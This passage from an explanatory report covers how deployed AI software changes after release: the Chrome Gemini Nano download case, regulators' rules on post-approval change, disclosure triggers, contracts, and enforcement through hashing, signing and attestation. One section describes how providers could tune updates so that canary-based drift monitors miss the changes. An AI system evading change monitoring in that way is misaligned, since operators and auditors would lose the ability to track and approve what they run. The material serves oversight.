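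To see more clearly where the learning happens, the inspector disconnects the machine from the network, makes the same corrections and runs the canary set. If the answers still adapt, the software is learning locally. If they stop adapting, the learning may happen on the provider's servers, or the program may not save corrections without a connection.

### The Chrome case

The most detailed public example of such an inspection is in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, which the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published on his own website, That Privacy Guy, on 4 May 2026. On 23 April, Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of websites. A program controlled the browser, and no person used the keyboard or mouse. Six days later, a routine check of folder sizes showed that the profile contained a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin.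 It held the weights of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that runs on the user's computer.

macOS keeps a log of files that programs create, change and delete. From it Hanff worked out that Chrome had created the folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April, had begun unpacking the model by 16:47:22 and had moved it into place at 16:53:22. The whole installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Four smaller models registered themselves in the profile at about the same time.

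Three other records matched the log. Chrome's state file contained the same version number, 2025.8.8.1141, and recorded one test run of the model. Such a run could put load on an idle graphics card without any training. Chrome's feature settings showed that background downloading was on. Google's updater, which a scheduled job starts every hour, had fetched a 7 MB control file on 20 April, but Chrome itself downloaded the 4 GB of weights, so an inspector who watched only the updater would have missed them.

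Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* soon reported finding the file in the hidden Library folder of a Mac, where Hanff had said it would be. Hanff relied on reports from Windows users for the claim that the file returns after deletion. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, Steiner (2025) had already replied in October 2025 to a user on a Google forum who had turned off all the Gemini Nano settings and deleted the folder, only for it to come back.

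Google responded on 6 May with a statement, which *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (Kerns, 2026) reported. It said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports features such as scam detection, and that Chrome removes it when a computer runs low on resources. In February, Google had begun giving users a switch that removes the model and stops further downloads. Kerns looked for the switch in Chrome on a Mac and could not find it.

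Hanff rejected this reply in That Privacy Guy's *google gaslights despite evidence*, arguing that the settings page appeared only after the model had been downloaded. The feature settings from the test profile partly support this, because the same rollout controlled both the download and the settings page. Hanff also argues that European privacy law required consent first, which is separate from whether the model learns.

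Google later made its help page clearer. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reported that by August the page specified about 20 GB of free space and an unmetered connection for the download, although the installed model still took about 4 GB. The page also warned that deleting the files by hand does not prevent another download. Turning off the "On-device AI" switch prevents it.

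The cause of the download in Hanff's profile is less certain. According to Google's developer guide *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download starts when a website or other application first calls one of Chrome's AI functions. In a fresh profile with scam detection on, even checking whether the model is available can start it. Hanff's profile was fresh and was loading other people's websites, so one of them may have triggered the download. Hanff blames the background-download setting, and the help text reproduced in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* does allow background downloads to keep features ready. Under either explanation, nobody using the computer had asked for the model.

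The evidence shows that Chrome installed a model silently, but not that the model learned anything on the computer. Google's documentation describes new versions that Google releases and Chrome downloads whole. It neither mentions nor denies training on users' machines. Hanff's test could not have determined whether the model learned. The untouched profile made the evidence about installation unusually clean, but left no user to learn from, and the macOS log can show that a file arrived or changed, but not what was in it.

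An operator could test for local learning by hashing weights.bin on two computers with the same version, using one of them for several weeks and comparing again. A few ordinary features of Chrome could mislead the inspector:

- Chrome chooses a larger or smaller model depending on the graphics hardware, so two computers may have different files from the start.
- The same folder holds files named adapter_cache.bin and encoder_cache.bin, which by their names are caches and may change for reasons unrelated to learning.
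- Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs short, so a missing file does not mean that somebody removed it.
- Some features add a small extra set of weights, called LoRA weights, to the main model. Chrome checks for new ones every day, so a feature can change while weights.bin keeps the same hash.

Even a model that doesn't learn locally can change without the operator deciding to change it. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, and switches to it as soon as the download finishes. Answering a question from Ellis (2025) in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Thomas Steiner of Google wrote that users "won't know when an update has happened" and cannot keep an older version. But an internal Chrome page shows the installed version, so an operator can record it and check later whether it has changed.

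The Chrome case also shows why operators need to watch outgoing traffic. Chrome 147 described its local models as working "without sending your data to Google servers". heise online's *Chrome* confirmed that those words were missing from version 148 and called the reason unclear. In That Privacy Guy's *google quietly removes on device ai privacy claim*, Hanff asked Google whether the old text had been wrong, the design had changed or lawyers had advised removing it. An operator who relied on the deleted words now has to check whether data leaves the computer, although the deletion is not evidence that it does.

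### An inventory for one product

Suppose a firm inspects an office suite that filters mail, suggests replies and searches documents. It runs two copies for 14 days, using one and leaving the other idle. On the used copy, 212 files change, and 171 of them also change on the idle copy. Nine of those 171, including the reply model, end up identical on both machines, which marks them as updates. The other 162 files that change on both copies look like logs and caches, and restoring all their old versions together does not affect the suite's answers.

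That leaves 41 files that changed only on the used copy. When the inspector restores all 41, the mail filter and the document search give their old answers again. Restoring smaller and smaller groups narrows the cause to two files, and both features keep adapting when the machine is offline. The reply suggestions never adapt on either machine, but the suite uploads about 6 MB every night, and the provider confirms in writing that it trains the reply model on customers' responses.

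The inspector then writes down, for each component, what the tests showed and what only the provider can answer:

| | Mail filter | Reply suggestions | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Word weights and a bias | All the weights of a shared model | An index of documents |
| Whose data | This user's spam reports | Responses from every customer that shares them | The firm's own documents |
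| Where it is | mail_filter.db in the user's profile | The provider's servers, with a copy in reply_model.onnx | search_index.db in the user's profile |
| How often | After every report | Monthly, according to the provider; once during the test | Whenever a user saves a document |
| How to switch it off | A setting stops new learning but keeps the old weights | A setting stops uploads, but new models still arrive | A setting stops indexing and deletes the index |
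| Evidence | Restoring the old file brought back the old scores | The same new hash appeared on both machines | Restoring the old file removed new documents from the results |
| Still unknown | How far other users' filters have moved | What the nightly upload contains | Whether the provider keeps a copy of the index |

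## What regulators allow a system to learn after approval

Regulators already limit how software can change after approval, and they have taken three approaches. Europe's aviation regulator accepts only frozen models. The US medical device regulator can approve a list of future changes together with the device. The EU's AI Act allows changes but requires a new assessment for large ones, unless the provider planned and documented them at the start.

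Suppose a hospital buys a tool that gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for signs of pneumonia and flags every image that scores 0.50 or more. Radiologists record whether they accept or reject each flag. Every Sunday night, the tool raises the threshold by 0.01 if they rejected more than half of the week's flags, and lowers it by 0.01 if they rejected less than a quarter. The model's weights never change, but the threshold is learned state because the tool adjusts it using data collected in use.

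The manufacturer also has a fixed test set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. At a threshold of 0.50, the tool flags 184 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (92% sensitivity) and 80 of the 800 without it. Assume that each rise of 0.01 misses one more patient with pneumonia and avoids two false alarms. One week's change is tiny, but after 20 rises the threshold is 0.70 and the sensitivity is 82%. In a hospital where one patient in twenty has pneumonia, more than half of the flags would still be false alarms, so the tool would keep raising the threshold. Its updates can't account for the patients it misses, because nobody records a verdict on images it didn't flag.

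### Aviation: frozen models only

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the strictest position. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers only offline learning, in which the developer finishes training before approval and the model stays frozen afterwards. It does not cover online learning, in which the model learns during operation.

The paper guides companies that seek approval before formal rules exist, so the exclusion is a gap in the guidance, not a legal ban. EASA also restricts even frozen models. At first, it will not accept those trained on labelled examples in the two most safety-critical classes of software. It will accept those trained on unlabelled data only where a failure would have minor effects.

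EASA proposed formal rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It describes them as detailed specifications responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA said that under the proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would train offline and introduce new models through controlled, documented changes. The concept paper did not cover online learning, so the proposal, as EASA describes it, is stricter.

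In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a human watching remotely or with nobody present. Neither addition requires a model to learn in operation, since a developer can train a model by reinforcement in a simulator and then freeze it. The announcement does not mention online learning. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators lists both the 2025 proposal and the third issue among the agency's current work, but it does not mention online learning either. The two documents therefore give no sign that EASA has dropped the restriction, but they do not confirm that it remains.

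The rules are also unfinished. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that the second proposal would connect the general requirements to existing aviation law.

Because even a frozen model is subject to drift, EASA expects operators to monitor models in service and keep traceable records. When operators find a problem, the developer prepares a new model and submits it as a change. Air traffic control providers already follow a formal process like this for each change to their equipment, software or procedures, and the authority approves the complete change.

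If medical regulators took EASA's approach, the X-ray tool's threshold would have to stay at 0.50. The manufacturer could still collect the radiologists' verdicts, calculate a better threshold offline, test it and release it as a new version. The approval would have to cover the threshold as well as the weights, because freezing only the weights would let the tool keep adjusting its threshold. EASA's paper avoids this gap by grouping the model with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

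Freezing a tool delays its adjustment to new conditions. If pneumonia becomes more common in winter, the tool keeps its summer threshold until somebody releases a new version. But a returning auditor only needs to ask which version the hospital is running.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and manufacturers usually have to apply again if they later make a significant change. The FDA's version of a change control plan, called a predetermined change control plan, avoids some of those applications. It is a document, approved in advance, that lists the changes a system may undergo and how each will be tested. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act authorizes these plans for all kinds of medical devices.

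The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current advice for AI devices. It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version. The advice is not binding, and a manufacturer can choose not to have a plan. The table shows how the three parts might look for the X-ray tool.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | For the X-ray tool |
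|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and the performance the changed device must reach | The threshold may move by 0.01 a week and must stay between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release each change | Before each move, the tool must flag at least 180 of the 200 sick patients in the test set and at most 90 of the 800 healthy ones |
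| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks | Fewer false alarms against more missed pneumonia, including the effect of several moves in one direction |

In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained how a manufacturer uses an approved plan. The manufacturer checks that the description of modifications includes the change, and that it has followed the protocol's methods and met the protocol's performance requirements. If so, it records the change in its own quality system and releases it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and the change will usually need a new application.

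Under this plan, the X-ray tool could raise its threshold four times, to 0.54, where it flags 180 of the sick patients and passes the performance test. The permitted range also includes 0.55, but the tool would then flag only 179 and fail the test, so the threshold must stay at 0.54.

In its 2024 text, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether each change will be automatic or manual. Software makes an automatic change by itself, while a manual change needs a person to act, review or decide before it takes effect. Automatic changes can be part of a plan, so the FDA does not require a frozen model. But when nobody reviews a change before it takes effect, the software has to run the tests and reject a change that fails. To move its threshold automatically, the X-ray tool would need the test set, or a connection to it, and code that keeps the old threshold after a failed test. If an engineer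 instead checked the test results each Monday and approved the new threshold, the change would be manual.

Manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites. If the X-ray tool learns separately in each hospital, one copy might be at 0.47 and another at 0.54, and both would comply with the plan.

The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After a change, the manufacturer should update the labelling to describe what changed and how the device now performs, and should tell users how they will learn about such changes. The hospital should therefore be able to find out that the threshold is now 0.54 and the sensitivity 90%. It would not be enough for the manual to state that the threshold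 "may adjust over time".

Two further rules limit how much a device can change from the version the FDA reviewed. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, FDA staff said, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be compared with a predecessor that had already changed. Manufacturers will also generally need a new application to change the plan itself.

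The FDA approves the plan but does not check each change, which is the weak point for an auditor. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results. A hospital should ask for the plan's limits and the test result behind each change, because without them it knows only that a good procedure exists. It should also ask where the test X-rays came from, because the tool could pass every weekly test on 1,000 images from adults and still do badly in a children's hospital.

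### The EU: reassessment after a substantial modification

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including hiring tools and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data, record-keeping and human oversight. A substantially modified system legally counts as a new one, so it needs another assessment.

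Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. The size of the change is not a criterion, so a large change can be exempt if the provider planned it in that assessment.

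Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's plan, and a manufacturer that sells in both markets could probably reuse much of the text. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, points out that changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

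If a system continues to learn, Article 15 also requires its developer to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The X-ray tool has this problem because its flags determine which images receive a verdict. The manufacturer could address it by having radiologists examine a random sample of unflagged images every week and count the missed cases as well as the false alarms.

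If its technical documentation includes the range and the tests, the tool could move from 0.50 to 0.54 in Europe without a new assessment. Otherwise, the outcome is harder to predict. A manufacturer could argue that a single rise does not affect compliance, because it lowers the sensitivity by half a percentage point. That argument would be hard to sustain after twenty rises had lowered the sensitivity by ten points, if the manufacturer had declared a sensitivity of 92%. The Act does not specify which rise would make the modification substantial.

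CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The check must compare the tool with the version that went through the original assessment. A comparison with last week's version would show a loss of only half a point each time and never trigger an alert.

CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that a modification does not change. If only the threshold changes, the manufacturer can reuse its earlier tests of how the tool reads image files.

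### When an operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. If the hospital overrode the tool's limits and let the threshold rise to 0.70, the hospital might have to arrange the new assessment instead of the company that first sold the system. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information. But CERRE finds no direct duty for whoever made the modification to tell the original provider about it.

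The line is hard to find in ordinary use. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the same tool for every job it advertises.
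- It retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift results slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the accuracy changes significantly.

The second and third of these look like routine maintenance to the people doing them. An operator that plans to retrain or adjust a high-risk tool should ask the vendor beforehand whether the original assessment covered the change. The last is the most likely to be silent, because the vendor can make the change without involving the retailer.

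Providers also have some control over which changes require a new assessment because, as CERRE notes, they can choose how broadly to define the scope of the initial one. A broad scope leaves more room for later changes, but the provider must assess more at the start. If a system has never needed a new assessment, it may have hardly changed, or its provider may have planned for a great deal of change.

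A change to one AI system can also affect another that depends on it. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its change control plan allows. Scoring improves for elderly patients, but the ward system now receives inputs unlike those its provider tested, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification, so the hospital should re-test the ward system whenever the scoring system changes.

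A provider may also test an updated model on some users before releasing it to everyone. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a test inside an existing service counts as research, which the Act largely exempts, or as deployment of the modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a test plan, registration and informed consent.

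### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or help to keep safe, a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device.

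The later date applies to the X-ray tool if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main system and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning could therefore lose its exemption through a change nobody decided to make. The exemption also ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, whether or not they have changed.

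The Act requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the Omnibus, authorities will also be able to fine companies that breach this duty. This should help a vendor that builds on somebody else's model to insist on being told about updates.

### Guidelines that do not exist yet

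The European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but as of June 2026 CERRE still listed them as forthcoming. In May, the Commission issued a separate draft on which systems count as high-risk, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), in which it promises further guidelines on requirements and obligations. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft. Even final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

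CERRE recommends that the guidelines include general criteria, a list of places where changes occur, and examples of changes that do and do not count. The criteria are new functions that create or increase risk, significant changes in performance, and significant changes in properties such as bias and robustness. The list includes the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the human oversight arrangements, so a change to a system prompt or a safety filter could count even if the weights stay the same.

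It also cites two precedents. European guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. Draft guidance on that law calls for checking whether an update introduces new threats or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones.

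CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules and warns that a strict reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from exempting routine updates. CERRE says the views are the author's own. It also suggests a cumulative check, which would be less convenient for those companies, but wants the extra compliance burden weighed before anyone adopts it.

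### The logs that the Act requires

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have logs that could reveal a change. Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers, the organisations that use a system (under Article 26), must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

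Article 12 does not list learned values, such as a threshold, among the things to record. But a provider would struggle to justify leaving the threshold out of the X-ray tool's log, because without it the log would hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a system that changes slowly. An auditor who visits the hospital once a year could find about 26 weekly thresholds and no record of the 26 before them. If the threshold rose mostly in the first half of the year, the remaining log would show it nearly stable at the wrong level. Hospitals should keep the record of changes for as long as they rely on the tool, even if they delete the much larger log of individual X-rays sooner.

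### Banks and models that recalibrate themselves

Bank supervisors expect a bank to control its models and to have people independent of the developers validate them, but they usually do not approve each model before use. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority sets out these expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The expectations include an inventory of models, independent validation and continued monitoring. In 2011, US regulators told banks to validate material changes to their models, in guidance called SR 11-7 that they have since replaced.

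This arrangement works well when a developer proposes a change and a validator reviews it, but a credit model that recalibrates itself every night changes without a developer proposing anything. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand how far the model may move before a recalibration counts as a material change, in effect writing its own change control plan. It should measure that distance from the last validated version, for the same reason the hospital should.

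### Three proposed triggers for disclosure

The European test depends on an initial assessment, and most general-purpose models have never had one. When a provider updates a chatbot, there is no approved version to compare the update with. CERRE lists this as a gap that guidelines should address. The problem also affects the operator of a remote service, who may want to know about an update even if the law does not class the service as high-risk.

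Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard of providers' disclosures appears earlier, propose three triggers, based on capability, drift and components, that would oblige a provider to disclose an update. No regulator has adopted the proposal.

A capability trigger fires when the model's abilities change, such as when its score on a test of hacking skill rises by a large amount. A drift trigger fires on behavioural divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities on a canary set have moved between two points in time. A component trigger fires when part of the system changes, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier or the router, whatever the effect on the answers.

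Each trigger can catch changes that the others miss. A model might gain one dangerous skill while its answers to ordinary questions barely change, so only the capability trigger would fire. A provider might store the weights in a more compact format that slightly shifts many answers, which could set off the drift trigger without any gain in capability. A new safety filter might affect only rare requests that neither set of tests includes, so only the component trigger would catch it.

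The X-ray tool shows why the choice of measurement matters. When its threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.51, every X-ray keeps the same score, so a drift test based on scores would find no change. A test based on the final flags would detect the move, but only if the canary set included an image that scores between 0.50 and 0.51. A component trigger that covered the threshold would respond to every move, but that could mean 52 notices a year, and the hospital might soon stop reading them.

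One objection is that providers may tune their models to the test. A provider that knows the canary questions and how much drift would require disclosure can train an update so that its answers to those questions barely change while its other answers change freely. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers who want to release on time will prefer the version of an update that avoids the paperwork. Over many releases, this selects for changes that the test does not detect. The same could happen under the FDA's plans if a manufacturer tuned the X-ray tool to its 1,000 test images.

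Keeping the questions secret would make this harder. An independent body could hold them and replace some regularly, although a provider that hosts the model sees every question put to it and might learn to recognise them. Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare results over time, so the body would need to keep some old ones. The component trigger does not depend on test scores and is much harder to tune against, but it relies on the provider to report honestly because outsiders usually cannot see the components. The triggers are therefore more useful together, since a provider that reports no component changes would have to explain any large shift in answers that an outside test finds.

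## Forbidding background learning and enforcing the ban

An operator can forbid background learning altogether or allow it within limits. Under a full ban, the weights and all other learned state stay as they were in the last approved release. A ban is easy to check because each file's hash can be compared with the approved hash, and nobody has to judge whether a change was harmless. A ban also keeps earlier audits useful for longer.

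Some components are of little use if they cannot change. If the firm froze the document search index in the office suite inspected earlier, nobody could find this week's contracts. Other components can learn safely within a limit that the operator can measure. For example, a limit of −0.5 on the spam filter's bias would allow the adjustments from two reports of the invoice message and block the third. A message without the word "invoice" could then never score above 0.38. A change control plan sets limits like this in advance, but somebody has to test and record every change.

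The firm can therefore choose differently for each component. It might freeze the suite's reply model, limit the mail filter's learning and let the search index grow. A full ban makes more sense where a mistake could injure someone, or where nobody can say what limit would be safe.

### What the contract should say

The contract is the weakest control because it prevents nothing by itself, but the other controls depend on its definition of change. If a contract forbids only "retraining the model", the provider can rewrite the system prompt or move a threshold without breaking it. The definition should cover the weights, any other learned state and every setting that affects the answers, whether the change comes from learning or from an engineer. For the settings, an operator can use Abraham and Bucknall's list for their component trigger: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, access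 to tools, computation budgets and tokenizers (the programs that split text into the units a model reads).

The notice period should be long enough for the operator to run its own tests. If the operator needs ten working days to test a release and five more to try it on a small group, that is three weeks, so 30 days' notice leaves a margin. Security fixes cannot wait that long, so the contract can let the provider install them at once if they change nothing else and the provider reports them the same day. Without the first condition, a provider could deliver a new model inside a security patch.

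The operator also needs written permission to test. Most large providers restrict benchmarking in some way, and Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, prohibits it too. The permission should cover showing the results to auditors and regulators. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. Until a legislature adopts something similar, permission has to come from the contract.

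A right to roll back lets the operator return to the previous version if a new one causes trouble. The right should cover the learned state as well as the software, because reinstalling last month's mail filter would leave the numbers it learned this month in its database. With a remote service, only the provider can restore the old version, so the contract should specify how long the provider will keep it available.

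Providers may refuse these terms, especially to small customers. Even the US General Services Administration (GSA), a very large buyer that purchases for federal agencies, met industry objections when it proposed a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. The clause included change-management duties and would have overridden sellers' own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). By June, GSA had substantially revised the clause and was asking for comments again, according to the same law firm's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An operator that cannot negotiate can still choose a provider whose technical controls make some of these promises unnecessary.

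### Settings that limit learning

Opting out of training keeps the operator's data out of the provider's models, but the provider can still change those models, as Cursor's Privacy Mode showed. The operator also needs a setting that controls updates, such as Chrome's "On-device AI" switch. On a firm's computers, an administrator should apply such settings through an enterprise policy so that individual users can't reverse them.

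Turning off an assistant's memory may stop it from saving new notes but not from using old ones. To check both, the operator can tell the assistant an invented fact while memory is on, such as "our invoices go to desk 14", and confirm that it can repeat the fact in a new conversation. The operator then turns memory off, tells the assistant a second invented fact, and asks about both facts in another new conversation. The assistant should not be able to repeat either one.

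An operator who turns off background learning in the settings has to trust the provider's software to obey. New releases can also add features with their own settings, turned on by default, so the operator should export the settings after every release and compare them with the approved list.

### Fixing the version of a remote model

For a remote model, the most important setting is the model name in each request. The operator should use a snapshot identifier instead of an alias, and should check the provider's documentation to tell them apart, because a name without a date can be either. Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation, whereas DeepSeek's undated deepseek-chat was an alias.

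Even a request for a versioned model name may go to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama names to newer variants. The operator's software should compare the model name in each response with the one it requested, and stop if they differ. Because the provider fills in the name in the response, this check misses any substitution made under the same name.

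Replicate, a company that hosts models, has a stronger system. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a changed deployment gets a different identifier. Old versions remain available, so an operator can record the hash during testing and use it to call the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host they studied.

A provider could reuse a dated name such as "2025-08-07" for different files, but changing the files would change the hash. Customers still see only an identifier and the model's answers, so they have to trust Replicate to compute the hash correctly and run the version it identifies. A hash of the package also wouldn't cover anything the packaged program downloads when it starts. Still, Replicate's system shows that a host can offer fixed versions commercially.

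### Locking installed software

Operators can enforce a ban more directly on installed software, because they control the machine. For example, they can run the program under an account that has no permission to change the model files. If the program runs in a container, a package with its own isolated file system, the administrator can attach the model's folder as read-only storage. The program must not have administrator rights, or it could remove the restriction.

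Read-only files do not prevent learning in memory. The spam filter could load its two numbers at 8 a.m., adjust them after a report and block the invoice message by 9 a.m., while the file on disk still matched its approved hash. Restarting the program every night erases whatever it learned that day.

The provider can prevent background learning by leaving the training code out of the release. A search for training code can miss a simple update rule, so the operator should also submit many corrections and check whether the answers to the canary set change.

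A firewall can block uploads of training data and downloads of new models. This would end the office suite's nightly 6 MB upload. The suite may use the same connection to check its licence or fetch security fixes, so the firm should ask the provider which addresses each function needs. A firewall can't stop learning that happens locally, or keep data from a remote service that needs that data to answer requests.

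The strictest control is a launcher that hashes the model files and starts the program only if the hashes match the approved release. The launcher and the list of approved hashes must be stored where the program cannot change them. A hospital may need its X-ray tool to keep running, so if the check fails, its launcher should start a stored copy of the last approved release and raise an alarm.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has built such a check for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version. When somebody creates a workload with a particular label, the tool adds a small program that first checks the model's signature. If the check fails, the main program doesn't start. The tool doesn't check workloads without the label, and adding the label later has no effect until somebody recreates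 the workload. DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes adding a separate policy that blocks any workload using an unsigned model. Red Hat now distributes version 1.3.1 of the tool.

### How model signing works

A launcher needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hashes, and model signing provides one. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signatures on models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. It works in four steps:

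1. The provider's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
2. The program signs the whole manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature from the public key alone.
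3. The provider publishes the signature in a separate file, so the model files themselves stay the same.
4. The operator's program checks the signature, hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.

Hashing takes longer as the model grows, because the program has to read every byte. For large models, Sigstore's software can split files into pieces (1 GB by default) and hash them in parallel.

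Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates instead. A developer or automated training system proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where the company can look for models that a rogue employee signed in its name. Operators can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

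IBM already signs some of its models this way. Its *Signature verification* gives users a command that names the IBM account they should expect as the signer, and asks them to first check that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. However, according to the DevConf.CZ summary, organisations almost never sign AI models, although they routinely sign containers.

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the named signer signed them. The operator has to trust the signer to protect its key or account. With Sigstore's method, the operator also has to trust the login service, the certificate authority and the log. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves the recipient to decide which signed claims to accept.

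That decision determines whether signing can enforce a ban. Suppose the office suite's provider signs a new reply model on Tuesday without telling anyone. The signature is valid, so a launcher that accepts anything the provider has signed will run the new model. The firm should sign each release with its own key after testing it, and set the launcher to accept only that signature. The firm's signatures on older releases remain valid, so the launcher must also check that a release is the current one.

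The signature covers only the files in the manifest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the hashing software, explains that the software hashes only files inside the model's folder and that users can set it to ignore particular files there. The mail filter's database is in the user's profile, so a signature on the program's folder would not cover it. Even if the provider moved the database into that folder, it might add the database to the ignore list so that the first spam report would not invalidate the signature. An operator should read that list before relying on the signature.

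### How remote attestation works

A signature does not help much with a remote service, because the provider would check it on its own machine and report the result. With remote attestation, the report comes from a protected area of the processor, of the kind Google uses to train Gboard. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how this could work for a secret model run by an open-source server program. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, use attestation for a service that passes requests on to AI providers. Together, the two papers suggest a procedure like this:

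1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the program loaded into it. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The program loads the model's weights, hashes them and adds the result to its report.
3. The operator's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and that number, which shows that the report is new.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares both hashes with the expected values.
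5. The operator's software sends its data only if everything matches.

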